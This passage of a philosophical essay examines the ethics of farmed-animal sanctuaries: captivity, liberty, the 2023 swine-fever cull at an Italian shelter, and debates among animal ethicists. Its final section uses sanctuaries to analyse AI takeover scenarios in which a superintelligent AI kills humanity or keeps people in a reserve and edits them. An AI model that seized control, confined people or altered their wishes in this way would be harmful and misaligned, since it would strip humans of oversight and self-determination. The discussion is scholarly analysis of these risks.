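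Abrell calls this "sacrificial citizenship", adapting a term from the political theorist Wendy Brown. Keepers make sacrifices too, but they chose the work. The word "citizenship" makes the residents' position sound better than it is, because citizens usually have some say in what their community asks them to give up, while residents are more like conscripts.

Still, some limits are not worth objecting to, since any two animals who share a barn restrict each other a little. A keeper should worry more when the loss is serious, when a milder measure would work, or when the same animal keeps losing. Keepers might castrate a bad-tempered ram to calm him, then pen him alone because he still fights, and later pass him over for expensive treatment because few visitors like him. Each decision might look reasonable, and keepers who make them years apart may never notice that the same animal lost each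 time. A written record of who loses by each decision would make this easier to see. Abrell's long fieldwork is good evidence of how such trade-offs arise, but it covers too few sites to show how often one animal bears too many of them.

### Residents as property

Cruelty laws and any promises made to donors or adopters also limit the keepers. Within those limits, a sanctuary that owns a cow may move her, sell her or have a vet kill her. In law a farmed animal is property, as Eccles and Chang note, and rescue does not normally change this. Ownership helps the sanctuary, because a farmer who has given up a cow cannot simply demand her back, but it does much less for the cow. A neighbour generally cannot ask a court to move her because she would be happier elsewhere, and an advocate at the sanctuary would have only the powers that the owner chose to grant.

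The animals may also lose their owner. Many sanctuaries begin on land that belongs to a founder or a family. If the founder personally owns the animals, they may pass to heirs who don't want them when she dies, or her creditors may have a claim on them if she goes bankrupt. Forming a charity separates the animals from the founder's estate and creates a board that can continue after her death, but the charity can still run out of money to feed them.

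The residents then need places at other sanctuaries, which are often full. If VINE closed, and other sanctuaries took ten of its more than 500 residents each, about 50 would have to agree, roughly as many as Donaldson and Kymlicka counted in the whole United States in 2015. A keeper who accepts a calf promises care that may last 20 years, but funds it with donations that arrive year by year. A reserve fund and written agreements with other sanctuaries would make that promise safer, but the sanctuary would have to turn away some animals whom it could afford to feed today.

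### When the state orders the killing

Even a well-governed, well-funded sanctuary can lose its residents to a disease order. Eccles and Chang describe how governments can require sanctuaries to kill their birds during an avian influenza outbreak. Officials treat these birds as a threat to commercial flocks, even though the birds have permanently left food production. Eccles and Chang draw on the theorist Dinesh Wadiwel, who argues that people are waging a war against animals and that human sovereignty makes it look lawful. In their view, no sanctuary is ever fully outside that war.

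This explains why the rules give so little weight to a rescued hen's life, but some orders may still be justified. Avian influenza can infect people and wild birds, so officials have reasons to control it beyond protecting farmers' profits. Governments can also order keepers to shut birds indoors until the danger passes. That is far better than killing them, but it would be a drastic change for ducks like VINE's Muscovies, who fly in and out as they please. Keepers would have to catch them and find indoor space, which a sanctuary with only night coops may not have.

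In 2023, keepers in Italy could do little against an order to kill their pigs. Progetto Cuori Liberi ran a shelter for seized and abandoned animals at Sairano, in the province of Pavia. African swine fever, a virus that kills most of the pigs it infects but does not infect people, was already in the area. 3tres3's *ASF Italy* (2023) reports outbreaks that August and September on five large farms near Pavia, affecting over 12,000 pigs. Two of the shelter's pigs died, and tests found the virus. The local health agency ordered all the others killed immediately.

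Animal groups appealed to the regional administrative court. According to Rivetti, an activist, the court set a hearing for 5 October but did not suspend the order. L'Indipendente's *Le autorità vogliono abbattere i maiali del Santuario di Sairano* (2023) reports that vets arrived on Friday 15 September to kill 35 pigs but left without doing so, and that activists barricaded themselves inside. L'Indipendente's *Sairano* (2023) reports that riot police surrounded the shelter at dawn on 20 September and cleared the activists with truncheons. Vets then killed the pigs who were still alive.

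Most reports give their number as nine, though the animal rights organisation LAV (2024) lists ten names. The others presumably died of the disease, since the authorities later told the court that many pigs had died while the killing was pending. The hearing was still 15 days away.

In December 2024, the court declined to decide whether to annul the order, because the pigs were dead and annulment would no longer benefit anyone (Lottini 2025, *LA TUTELA DELLA SALUTE ANIMALE TRA INTERESSI CONFLIGGENTI E APPROCCIO ‘ONE HEALTH’*). It also refused damages. The groups had argued that the killing was itself the harm, but Italian law compensates claimants only for a material loss they can show they suffered, and the pigs' deaths did not count as one.

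The judges also found the order lawful. The groups argued that officials could have chosen a milder measure, because the European Union's general regulation on animal disease lists isolation, quarantine and vaccination alongside killing. But a more specific regulation requires officials to kill all the animals at a site with an outbreak of a disease in this category. Officials may postpone the killing if they give the animals emergency vaccinations, but there was no vaccine for swine fever. They may also spare certain animals, such as rare breeds and animals of high cultural or educational value. The judges doubted that the pigs had such value merely because the shelter did worthy work. They added that this exemption requires healthy animals to be clearly separated from sick ones, and the shelter's pigs had all lived together.

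The Italian veterinary federation FNOVI, which defends the officials, quotes the judges as writing that immediate killing would have been proportionate even if officials had been free to choose. The judges reasoned that the virus spread quickly, had no cure and threatened other animals and nearby farms. They also cited public health, although the virus does not infect people. Two months before the killing, Lottini reports, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had held that the state may take an animal's life only after strictly assessing whether this is necessary and proportionate, especially when the human interest is merely economic. But the European rule leaves officials almost nothing to assess at an infected site.

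The judges thought that a controlled death also spared the pigs a worse one. LAV's *SENTENZA TAR CUORI LIBERI* (2024) answers that some pigs survive the virus, and that killing them all at once stops anyone learning which care might help. It adds that when the keepers asked the health agency to euthanise several suffering pigs, the agency's vets came the next day, after those pigs had died. If this is true, the agency treated relieving pain as less urgent than carrying out its order.

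Preventing suffering is a strong reason to kill a pig who is already very ill, but a weak one when the pig has no symptoms. Lottini says every pig in this case had symptoms. If that was true of the last nine, they probably lost little by being killed. But the rule would have required their deaths even if they had been well, and the argument for the order would then rest on protecting other animals. Plant Based News reports that culls on 12 farms in Lombardy had already killed 34,000 pigs that year, and by October 2024 the national total was nearly 120,000, according to ABC News' *Swine fever sweeps Italy's north, threatening production of prized prosciutto and livelihoods*. Killing the shelter's pigs did not end the epidemic, though it may have prevented some infections.

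A shelter near Rome had done better the year before. Wanted in Rome's *Calls for pigs in Rome sanctuary to be spared* describes how a court gave the animals of Sfattoria degli Ultimi a temporary reprieve in August 2022, after the courts had first refused one. The two cases differ in several ways:

| | Sfattoria degli Ultimi, 2022 | Cuori Liberi, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | About 140 healthy pigs and wild boar | 35 pigs under the order, about nine alive on the day |
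| Virus found at the shelter? | No, but the shelter was in a restricted zone | Yes |
| Did officials have a choice? | Yes | No, unless an exemption applied |
| Reprieve before judgment? | Yes | No |
| Educational value | Officials should have considered it | The judges doubted it |
| Judgment | Order unlawful | Order lawful |

The virus explains most of the legal difference. The reprieve also mattered, because the Rome court could still save animals when it ruled in October 2022. In the Lombardy case the animals were already dead, and the court could only consider what their deaths were worth to other people. Suspending every order until a hearing would be dangerous with a virus that spreads this fast. A judge could instead hear such a case within a day or two and let officials test and isolate any pigs who seemed healthy, if the European rules allowed it.

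After the Lombardy ruling, LAV and other groups announced an appeal to the Council of State. Lottini also describes a 2022 bill that would give shelters their own legal category, on the grounds that their animals are not food and their keepers can follow strict hygiene rules. A ministerial decree of March 2023 defined such shelters, but farm rules still apply to them. A separate category could help a healthy shelter in a restricted zone, where officials have a choice, but it would help an infected one much less because Italian law cannot override a European requirement to kill the animals.

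Keepers who want to qualify for an exemption would do best to house their pigs in separate groups before any virus arrives. That would mean giving up some of the free mixing that Donaldson and Kymlicka recommend, and the Pig Preserve would have to divide its pigs with fences.

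## Respect or benevolent captivity

Fences between the Pig Preserve's pigs might one day save some of them from a disease order, but the pigs would need those fences only because of rules that people wrote. Many restrictions at sanctuaries are like this. Keepers have good reasons for them, other people created the circumstances, and the residents bear the cost. Some critics, including people who run sanctuaries, doubt that good intentions make the arrangement just. Their charge has four steps:

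1. Residents are captives.
2. Captivity wrongs a being who has an interest in directing her own life, unless she needs it for her own sake.
3. Much of the control at a sanctuary serves other rescues, the keepers or advocacy instead.
4. So sanctuaries wrong their residents to that extent.

The conclusion is limited. It implies that it is wrong to castrate a ram only to save places, or to put up a fence only to shorten the morning count. It doesn't equate sanctuaries with farms or imply that they should close, and it allows the coop that protects Baldy, VINE's rooster, from foxes. But each of the argument's first three steps is open to dispute.

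### Can a member be a captive?

Nearly every resident fits Gruen's definition of a captive, since keepers confine her, control her and meet her basic needs. *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson 2014) describes the same animals as members of a society. People made them members, though only as a servant caste, by taking their ancestors out of the wild, breeding them to depend on human care, putting them to work and leaving them no quick way back to the wild. Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that when a society has kept slaves, justice means giving the slaves' descendants full membership where they are, rather than sending them to Africa or making them found a society of their own. For a cow, membership would include a right to stay, health care, safe work, retirement, and a claim to have her interests counted when people decide what is good for everyone.

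A member's home can have a boundary without being a prison. Stephen Blatti, commenting on Gruen's essay for the National Humanities Center, asked why citizens are not captives of the state, even though it restricts their movements and supplies many of their needs. He suggested that captivity requires both a captor and a freedom that the captive could have instead. Citizens have no such alternative, since everyone lives under some state. Gruen found both conditions helpful.

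The second condition does not clear sanctuaries of the charge, even though a broiler chicken has no free life to return to. If having nowhere to go meant that she was not captive, people could end an animal's captivity by destroying every place where she might live. Freedom also comes in degrees. The broiler could have a larger yard, and VINE's hill cows could have some of the 65 acres beyond their fence. The comparison with citizens also fails because citizens can usually complain, vote or emigrate.

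In Kymlicka and Donaldson's account, membership rules out forced exit, and they object to a Dutch project that makes Heck cattle live wild. Membership also requires people to help animals try "partial exits", which might lead by stages to a nearly feral life. A sanctuary that offers no exits therefore does not give its residents everything membership requires. Kymlicka and Donaldson do not claim that calling fenced animals members ends their confinement.

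They also tell a story that shows people can speak of respect for animals and still decide to kill them. Bill and Lou were oxen who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou hurt his leg, Bill refused to work with another ox. The college decided to kill both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college, which had described the oxen as belonging to a community of "care and respect", replied that the move would be too stressful for them. pattrice jones of VINE Sanctuary later wrote a book about the campaign to save them.

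The first premise is false for VINE's Muscovy ducks, who fly in and out, and only partly true for a cow who can get a gate opened by standing at it. It is true for most residents of other sanctuaries. Being a member does not change that, just as a man under house arrest is still confined even though he is a member of his household.

### Cochrane's case against an interest in liberty

The second premise assumes that residents have an interest in directing their own lives. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, Cochrane (2009) argues that most animals have no such interest, or at least that liberty matters to them only for the other good things it brings.

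Cochrane defines an interest as a component of well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Liberty could be a means to well-being, as money is, or it could be good in itself. To show that it is good in itself for people, he uses two characters who are happy without it. Truman Burbank, in the film *The Truman Show*, has friends and a loving wife, and doesn't know that they are actors in a television programme about him. The other is a slave whose upbringing has left her wanting only to serve her master. Both have pleasure and get what they want, yet most of us think each would be better off free. So liberty's value to them must lie in something besides pleasure and satisfied desires.

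Cochrane locates it in autonomy, which he defines as the capacity to frame, revise and pursue one's own conception of the good. An autonomous person doesn't just have desires, but can also step back from a desire, judge it by her values and change it. Truman and the slave have this capacity, but other people have already decided what they can do with it.

Cochrane accepts that vertebrates have desires and act on them. He finds no evidence that fish, frogs, rats or cats reflect on their desires, and concludes that the vast majority of animals are not autonomous. Great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions, so as a precaution he suggests treating their confinement as harmful. He compares a show-jumping horse with a child whom people breed, raise and train to be a gymnast. The gymnast's trainers harm her even if they are kind, because they impose a way of life on someone who could have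 chosen another. A horse cannot choose a way of life, so his trainers harm him only if the training hurts, frightens or endangers him.

Cochrane then considers two arguments that animals have an interest in liberty. The philosopher Tom Regan says that animals have "preference autonomy", the ability to act to satisfy their preferences. Cochrane agrees, but points out that a pet dog with a loving owner can exercise this ability all day, pursuing food, comfort and company, whereas even a kindly treated slave cannot plan her own life. Others say that animals need freedom to live as is natural for their species. Cochrane answers that this confuses being a good specimen with having a good life. A stag who fights for mates may be a better example of a stag, but if he loses and dies of his wounds, the fight was not good for him.

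If Cochrane is right, captivity alone does not wrong a cow who has pasture, company and good health, regardless of whose interests the fence serves. He still holds that animals can have rights and that people have direct obligations to them, so people may not treat them as they like. A fence therefore harms a cow if it leaves her bored or separates her from a friend. The charge against sanctuaries would then be about particular frustrations rather than captivity itself.

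His argument has a gap, however, because Truman's case shows that something besides pleasure matters for a being who can plan a life, but not what matters for a being who can't. The argument also applies to some people, since Cochrane says that others may treat addicts, children and the mentally disabled paternalistically because they lack the capacity for autonomy. It seems to follow that confining a contented, severely disabled care home resident just to save staff time would not be wrong in itself. Cochrane could accept this and add that such confinement usually causes distress, but many people would object to it even when it caused none.

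### What the replies to Cochrane achieve

Gruen rejects Cochrane's account of autonomy. She says that other animals may have no conception of the good life, but many make plans, form and break alliances, and adapt what they learn from one another. She counts this as autonomy because the animals follow their own wants rather than wants imposed from outside. She concludes that the liberty to act this way, within the range of behaviour typical of the species, is valuable in itself.

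Cochrane's example of the pet dog is a fairly good answer to this. If a fence never stops a cow from doing anything she wants, she still rules herself in Gruen's sense. If it does stop her, the harm may simply be her frustration. A sympathetic commentator on Gruen's essay similarly worried that depriving an animal of this kind of autonomy seems to amount to leaving her psychological needs unmet. In reply, Gruen also used *The Truman Show*, and said that even a happy captive would have a better life if she played a major part in meeting her own needs. A hen who scratches up worms would then be better off than one who gets the same worms in a dish. That is plausible, but a keeper can let a hen scratch for worms inside the fence. Gruen's reply therefore gives keepers a stronger reason to let residents do things for themselves than to let them out.

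*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* disputes which kind of liberty is at stake. Cochrane distinguishes negative liberty (the absence of interference) from positive liberty (control over one's own life) and republican liberty (the absence of anyone able to interfere at will). The article argues for the negative or republican kind, and holds that any being capable of agency has an interest in it and a right to be free. On the republican view, even the kindest keeper leaves her residents unfree, because she could stop being kind. So a hen can be free or unfree without having a life plan. Cochrane can agree and still ask what freedom does for the hen apart from what she gets by using it.

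*Liberty and valuing sentient life* argues from ordinary practice, starting with widespread public concern for animals' pain. Cochrane is wary of relying on people's reactions. He notes that fewer people feel uneasy about pets than about laboratory animals, so the unease may be about suffering rather than confinement.

In *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, Schmidt (2015) gives sanctuaries their most useful reply to Cochrane while accepting nearly all of Cochrane's argument. He leaves open whether freedom is good for animals in itself. He argues that even if it isn't, people can't ignore freedom and supply what is good for animals directly, because they often can't know in advance what that is. His example is a person who wants to teach and has nine other careers open to her. She takes the same job as someone who could only teach or do nothing, but she is better placed if she changes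 her mind.

Schmidt gives three reasons for valuing freedom in this way, and all of them apply to residents. Animals change, so what suits a piglet may not suit a grown pig. People also know less about what an animal wants than about what another person wants, because they cannot ask the animal. Finally, animals do badly when they have no control. In an experiment by Martin Seligman and Steve Maier, two groups of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one group could press a panel that stopped the shocks for both. The dogs with the panel recovered quickly, while the others later behaved as if nothing they did would help, even in quite different situations.

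A keeper's ignorance of what suits each animal matters more when she decides for many. Suppose she assigns 29 cows to either a hill or a yard and judges correctly for four out of five, a generous assumption. About six cows end up in the wrong place, and she cannot tell which six. If she leaves the gate between the two open, the cows can choose for themselves. Schmidt likewise argues that one cat may be happy to spend every day indoors, but that doesn't justify locking all cats in.

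Schmidt claims only a presumption in favour of freedom, which security or relief from suffering can outweigh. That presumption is enough to repair the second premise. Captivity is presumably bad for any being whose wants others don't fully know, so anyone who restricts such a being must have a good enough reason. A sanctuary has one if it confines a rooster to protect him from foxes, but not if it does so to finish the morning count early.

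### "There was no better option"

Keepers exercise the control described in the third premise when they castrate rams to leave places for rescued animals, open coops when the staff shift begins, and put residents on view to win over visitors. Weisberg says sanctuaries are arguably the only places whose main goal is animals' flourishing for its own sake, but that they must often take part in practices such as sterilisation and ear-tagging. Having that goal doesn't show that every measure a sanctuary takes serves it.

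Defenders usually reply that society leaves no better option. Other people own the land, the law treats a loose cow as a stray, and farms produce far more animals than sanctuaries could house. *Duties to Socialise with Domesticated Animals* discusses one alternative, Darren Chang's idea of "infiltration", in which people adopt farmed animals into city homes and hide them from the authorities. The animals would meet many more people, but this would also make it more likely that someone would report them.

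The reply works for only some restrictions. A keeper can test it by asking what would have to change outside the sanctuary before she could drop the restriction. For VINE's cow Faith to eat ferns beyond the fence, the neighbours and the law on strays might have to change. To take down a fence that only speeds up counting, a keeper needs another worker, whom she might be able to afford if she accepted fewer animals. If a ram could have had a vasectomy instead of being castrated, the keeper already had a better option.

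Even where the reply works, it doesn't refute the third premise. It admits that the control serves someone else and says that the keeper is not to blame. Whether that clears her depends on which of these descriptions fits what she did:

- A justified act is the right thing to do in the circumstances, even though someone loses by it.
- An excused act is wrong, but the person who did it deserves little or no blame, because she acted under pressure or could not have known better.
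- A reparative act responds to an earlier wrong and makes things better without undoing it.

Under the second premise, control is justified only if the resident needs it for her own sake. That is too narrow for any shared home, since VINE's keepers would then be wrong to bar a boisterous cow from the yard to protect the frail ones. Kymlicka and Donaldson say that members of a society owe one another civility, which means learning not to impose undue burdens on others. They also say that the rules must allow all members to flourish, and complain that people punish animals for small nuisances while ignoring the enormous burdens they place on animals. By this standard, keepers can be justified in restraining a resident to protect his companions, but not merely for convenience.

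Whether a keeper was justified or merely excused affects what she should do next. If castrating a ram was justified, she may castrate the next one. If she was merely excused, because no vet within reach would do a vasectomy, she should keep looking for one who will, and she has some reason to make it up to the ram.

A justified act can leave a debt too. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but still owes the friend an explanation and perhaps some amends. Gruen goes further about captivity, writing that keeping chimpanzees captive may be wrong even though freeing them would be at least as wrong, since most would die at once. The task is then to "do the least wrong". Other philosophers would say that a keeper who chooses the best available option does no wrong, and that any remaining wrong belongs to those who left her with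 such poor choices. That seems fairer to the keeper, but Gruen's way of putting it has a practical advantage, since a keeper who thinks a fence is still wrong is more likely to notice when she could move it.

### Five positions

Jones, Emmerman, Gruen, Francione and Scotton all accept that people should look after the animals who now live in sanctuaries. They disagree about what is wrong with the situation, and so about what would put it right. Only Emmerman writes directly about repair, so the other placements in this table are interpretations.

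| | The keeping is | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miriam Jones | Excused at best | Residents do not live on their own terms |
| Karen Emmerman | Repair | The earlier harm, and lifelong captivity itself |
| Lori Gruen | The least wrong option | Lost autonomy, and sometimes lost dignity |
| Gary Francione | Justified for animals already alive | People bred animals to depend on them |
| Guy Scotton | Repair, if it leads to friendship | Society keeps farmed animals out of its social life |

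Miriam Jones, VINE's co-founder, accepts the charge's first premise, that sanctuary residents are captive, in the title of her 2014 chapter, "Captivity in the Context of a Sanctuary for Formerly Farmed Animals". Doyle reports that keepers of wild animals similarly see captivity as limiting even in the best sanctuaries. Jones still runs a sanctuary, which is consistent with her view because she never says that a better alternative exists. She wants keepers to acknowledge that they hold animals captive, and one can agree without calling the residents' small liberties "fake freedoms". But her position gives keepers little help in telling necessary restrictions from needless ones, because she finds both troubling.

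The philosopher Emmerman argues that a sanctuary can do excellent work and still leave something wrong. Abrell's *Interrogating Captive Freedom* quotes Emmerman's description of sanctuaries as "one step in the work of moral repair rather than the final destination". Adopting a calf may have comforted Autumn, an elderly cow at VINE, but it did not bring back the nine calves she had lost to a dairy. Emmerman adds that even the best moral work is "tainted in some sense" when lifelong captivity is the most that people can offer.

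Her warning is partly for supporters. People who meet a rescued animal and hear her story feel relief, and may think that things have gone well in the world. This makes repair look complete when most of it has not begun. Gieseke distinguishes compensating residents for what they went through from symbolically compensating the animals who never reached a sanctuary. Keepers can partly compensate residents by giving them good lives. Symbolic compensation can't benefit the dead, so its value must lie in what it leads the living to do. Keepers are also rarely the people who did the harm. If a farmer profited from Autumn's calves, a volunteer who brushes Autumn is repairing a wrong on the farmer's behalf, and the farmer still owes something.

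Gruen shares much of this, but adds dignity to the list of what captives can lose. She says people deny others their dignity when they make them ridiculous, change their behaviour to suit human tastes, or prevent them from controlling their own lives. Her example is a circus bear in an apron pushing a pram. The idea also applies to a sanctuary that dresses a pig in a hat for a fundraising photograph, even if the pig doesn't mind. Gruen doubts that domestic animals have the "wild dignity" she sees in chimpanzees, but thinks people can still violate a dog's dignity. She also says people can go on living with domestic animals despite having power over them, but should pay attention to that power and use it with empathy. She therefore objects more to creating more captives than to sanctuaries.

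The legal scholar Gary Francione goes further, rejecting every human use of animals, however gentle, and comparing keeping them with slavery. He thinks people should care for the domesticated animals already alive and bring no more into existence. Sanctuaries with a no-breeding policy do both, but they share his reasons only if they would keep the policy even if there were no shortage of places.

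Kymlicka and Donaldson use the same comparison with slavery to reach the opposite conclusion, since the just response to slavery was to free people and admit them as equals. Nobody proposed that freed slaves should have no descendants. Francione can answer that freed slaves were able to run their own lives, whereas breeders have bred dependence into sheep's bodies. But dependence alone is not an injustice, since everyone depends on other people for years at a time and some people do for life. His argument therefore fits broilers much better than hardy sheep.

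In *Duties to Socialise with Domesticated Animals*, Guy Scotton argues that people should spend more time with these animals. He says people have drawn them into an unjust system of cooperation and dependence, and that they will get justice only if enough people pay attention to them. He considers friendship an indispensable source of that attention. He borrows from philosophers who say that people should counter their own biases by making themselves more likely to befriend those unlike them. Affection for pets does not seem to spread far to other animals by itself. Scotton cites a study in which people's views on animal experiments were much the same whether or not the animals belonged to pet species.

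The duty is what philosophers call imperfect, meaning that people have some choice about when and how to fulfil it. A phobia or past trauma overrides it, as does the animals' prior right to company of their own kind. Scotton says that both parties must be free to begin and end a meeting. At a sanctuary, a goat can usually end a meeting by walking away, but she can't leave the place where people come to meet her. Friendship therefore doesn't answer the objection that sanctuaries hold animals captive, just as a prisoner's friendship with a visitor doesn't show that he belongs in prison. But it does bring in people who care about a particular goat and don't work for her keepers.

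### The gate stands open

Suppose a sanctuary opens all its gates permanently. The keepers still put out hay and call the vet, but nobody brings back an animal that leaves. The neighbours have promised not to harm any animal that wanders onto their land. A year later, all the animals are still at the sanctuary.

Once the gate is open, the first premise fails because the keepers no longer confine the animals. The third survives in part, because keepers can still give injections, ration food and take eggs, and a ram they castrated last year to keep a place free is still castrated.

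The fact that residents stay is also weaker evidence of contentment than it seems. They may stay for the hay, or because they have learned that nothing they do makes any difference, like the dogs in experiments who could not stop the shocks. If a cow spends a week in the neighbour's wood and then walks home, her return is much better evidence.

Schmidt describes a real animal in nearly this position, a dog named Tommy on the street in Santiago, Chile, where Schmidt lived as a student. A family fed Tommy but did not own him. He usually slept at their house, barked at passing cars, visited the neighbours, and sometimes met Schmidt at the top of the street and walked him home. Tommy's case shows that an animal can rely on people for food and company and still decide how to spend the day. But a turkey might not be able to live that way, and the cars may have made the street unsafe even for Tommy.

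On Cochrane's view, the keepers had little reason to open the gate if the residents were already content, since the residents gained nothing and some could have been hurt. Schmidt would say that the keepers did not know the residents were content until they opened the gate, and that a heifer who stays this year may want to leave next year. Schmidt is more convincing on this point. The gate should stay open even though nobody uses it, as long as the residents can cope with the dangers outside.

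If the gate were open, Jones would have one less reason to call the sanctuary captivity, though forced treatment would still trouble her. Gruen could drop her complaint about confinement, but she would still ask how the keepers treat the animals who stay. For Emmerman, an open gate would end the animals' captivity but would not undo past harms, such as Autumn's loss of her calves.

Francione has the least reason to change his mind. He can say that the animals stay because people bred them to depend on humans, and that their staying is a symptom of that wrong. This may be true of a hen who would die in the woods. But if he says it about every animal who stays, nothing an animal does could count as evidence that she likes living with people. If a cow has tried living in the woods and come back, her return should be considered as possible evidence of what she prefers, even though people shaped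 her ancestors.

Scotton's argument depends on the open gate more than the others' do, because he thinks people can know that an animal wants their friendship only if she has plenty to do without them. He doesn't think staying is enough to show this, since a sheep may stay for the hay and the other sheep and avoid people all year. If she crosses the field to stand beside someone who has brought no food, when she could just as easily have left through the gate, she probably wants that person's company.

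## What sanctuaries suggest about a human reserve kept by an AI

People are the keepers at a sanctuary. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have imagined people as the residents instead, kept alive in a protected place by a far more capable AI. Such a human reserve would be captivity, but usually not post-exploitative custody, because the AI need never have used anyone for profit.

Whether an AI would keep people is a separate question from how they would live if it did. These writers compare people with pets, zoo animals, cows or ants, so the comparisons with sanctuaries below are inferences that go beyond their claims.

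### Pets, zoo animals and a terrarium

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that computers might take control permanently, and that people would be lucky if the machines kept them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even being kept as pets would be a disaster.

The physicist Max Tegmark described a similar future in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In the "Zookeeper" scenario, one of the book's twelve summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), an omnipotent AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk warns of a less deliberate outcome. He points out that when humans became much cleverer than other primates, they pushed the others into small habitats. Those habitats are more remnants than reserves, because apes can survive on land that nobody has taken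 yet without anyone choosing to keep them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI safety, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at thinking, would kill everyone. In their online supplement, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* discusses a reserve, which it calls a "terrarium". They think a reserve is unlikely and would be a tragedy even if the people inside were happy, because humanity could otherwise have spread through the stars. Another page, *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, describes an AI that keeps people only as historical relics, as preserved brains or digital records. That would be an archive rather than a reserve, which, like a sanctuary, has living residents.

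### Would an AI keep anyone?

The best-known exchange on this question followed Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted the claim in the title but doubted that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms. He wrote that people care a little about much weaker creatures, including about "the actual cows getting what they actually want". An AI that cared even slightly about people might leave them a tiny part of the universe. But he also gave an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

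Sanctuaries are better evidence for Christiano's premise than most of what people do with cows. Their keepers feed, house and treat a cow for life, at considerable cost, and get no milk or meat in return. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also from the supplement, argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would farm or employ people, but it does not rule out a reserve. Keepers buy hay for an old cow because they care about her, even though she is not an efficient solution to anything either. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need their other main point, that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

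According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, a student's summary of their book (Dineen, 2026), people looked after horses well while they needed them for transport, and still breed chickens, in poor conditions, because no technology has replaced them. Sanctuaries are a tiny exception to this pattern, with at most about one resident for every million land animals that people kill in a year. One in a million of the world's eight billion people would be 8,000.

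This ratio is a poor forecast, though, because an AI would have different reasons to kill. People kill farmed animals to eat them. An AI might have no use for human bodies but want the land, the energy or an end to human interference. Sparing people might also take a relatively small share of its resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, whereas someone who buys a farm for rescued cows may spend most of her savings. An AI that could draw on the whole sun would therefore need some kindness to keep people, but much less than a sanctuary founder needs.

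The number of AIs also matters. Suppose that 500 sanctuaries each depend on ten committed people. Then only one person in 1.6 million has to be a keeper, and everyone else only has to let the keepers buy land and feed their animals. Similarly, if there were many AIs with different values, one unusually kind AI might keep a human reserve, as long as the others did not interfere. Italian officials did interfere with the shelter at Sairano when swine fever reached its pigs. If a single AI controlled everything, nobody could overrule it, but people would depend on that particular AI caring about them.

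Even if it did, its concern for people might not get a share of its resources. Soares told Christiano that he might spend $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 satisfying them in a way that also taught them the meaning of friendship. Sanctuaries provide evidence for both men. Keepers don't replace a plain hen with a more appealing one, and they often try to find out what she wants. But their concern for her is mixed with other aims, such as persuading visitors to change their diet and saving places for other animals.

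It is also possible to care about individuals and still let their kind die out. One commenter in the same discussion loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, yet "would not bat an eyelid" at a future without them. Many sanctuary keepers feel much the same about domesticated breeds. Another commenter expects, after enough reflection, to give existing minds no special consideration over better ones that could exist. An AI that reached this view would replace people instead of keeping them. Keepers who use the displacement argument, by contrast, put existing animals first.

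The comparison is weakest on where this concern comes from. The reason people feel sorry for a sheep like Farm Sanctuary's Hilda is uncertain, but it may have to do with caring for babies or growing up among pets. Christiano summarises Yudkowsky as thinking that human kindness depends on so many accidents that an AI has almost no chance of developing it. Christiano replies that different accidents, including being trained to imitate people, could make an AI kind. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would adopt values just because they appear in what it learns from, and suspect that adopting values this way is a human quirk.

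Sanctuaries cannot settle this disagreement. People founded all of the hundreds that exist, so they are evidence about only one kind of mind. Soares paraphrased Christiano as reasoning that one such case might put the chance of similar concern in another mind at about 50%, and that arguments about accidents could lower this to 10% but not to 0.1%. Rejecting 0.1% is reasonable, because nobody understands future AIs well enough to be so sure. But the 50% mostly reflects ignorance, and sanctuaries hardly change it, since everyone in the debate already knew that some people are kind to animals.

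An AI that learned kindness from people might also learn their worse motives. One commenter asks why it could not also come to enjoy having arbitrary power over others, and would rather die than live with whatever that mixture of motives might produce. Humans run both sanctuaries and slaughterhouses, so an AI with similar motives might keep people alive without giving them a decent life.

### Fences and treatment

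Suppose, then, that an AI does keep some people, and means well. The main danger outside their reserve might be the AI's own factories. The AI would then have more trouble justifying its fence than VINE has, because VINE's keepers did not create the roads and guns outside theirs. It couldn't say that there was no better option, because it would have chosen both the danger and the fence. It would have a better excuse if the danger came from another AI, or from a war that people had started.

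A human reserve could be large. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an AI that devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to people. A billionth of the stars in the Milky Way alone would be at least a hundred. But VINE's cows would like to explore beyond their 50 or so acres, and people with a hundred stars might also want to go further. If the AI has no strong reason to stop them, the size of the territory does not justify confining them to it.

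In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes humans who serve ants, to illustrate how a superintelligence might serve people. In one story, the boundary around the ants exists out of respect, because humans treat the anthill as sacred and never alter it. The humans build laboratories on Mars and expand through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth and do not know what a planet is. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if this meant slightly different anthills. A sanctuary makes a smaller version of this mistake if it puts every chicken in a coop because it assumes chickens belong there, when some would prefer a tree.

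Medical treatment raises the opposite problem, because a keeper may change the animals too much. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that an AI with some wish to preserve people would also want to edit them, much as people who love nature might remove its most painful parasites. Sanctuaries give this worry some support. Castration makes a ram easier to house as well as infertile, and a hormone implant stops a hen laying and also removes her urge to nest. Each treatment may be justified, but the animal's contentment afterwards is poor evidence that it was, since the treatment helped to produce that contentment. Similarly, if an AI removed people's wish to leave its reserve, their satisfaction would not show that they would have agreed to the change beforehand.

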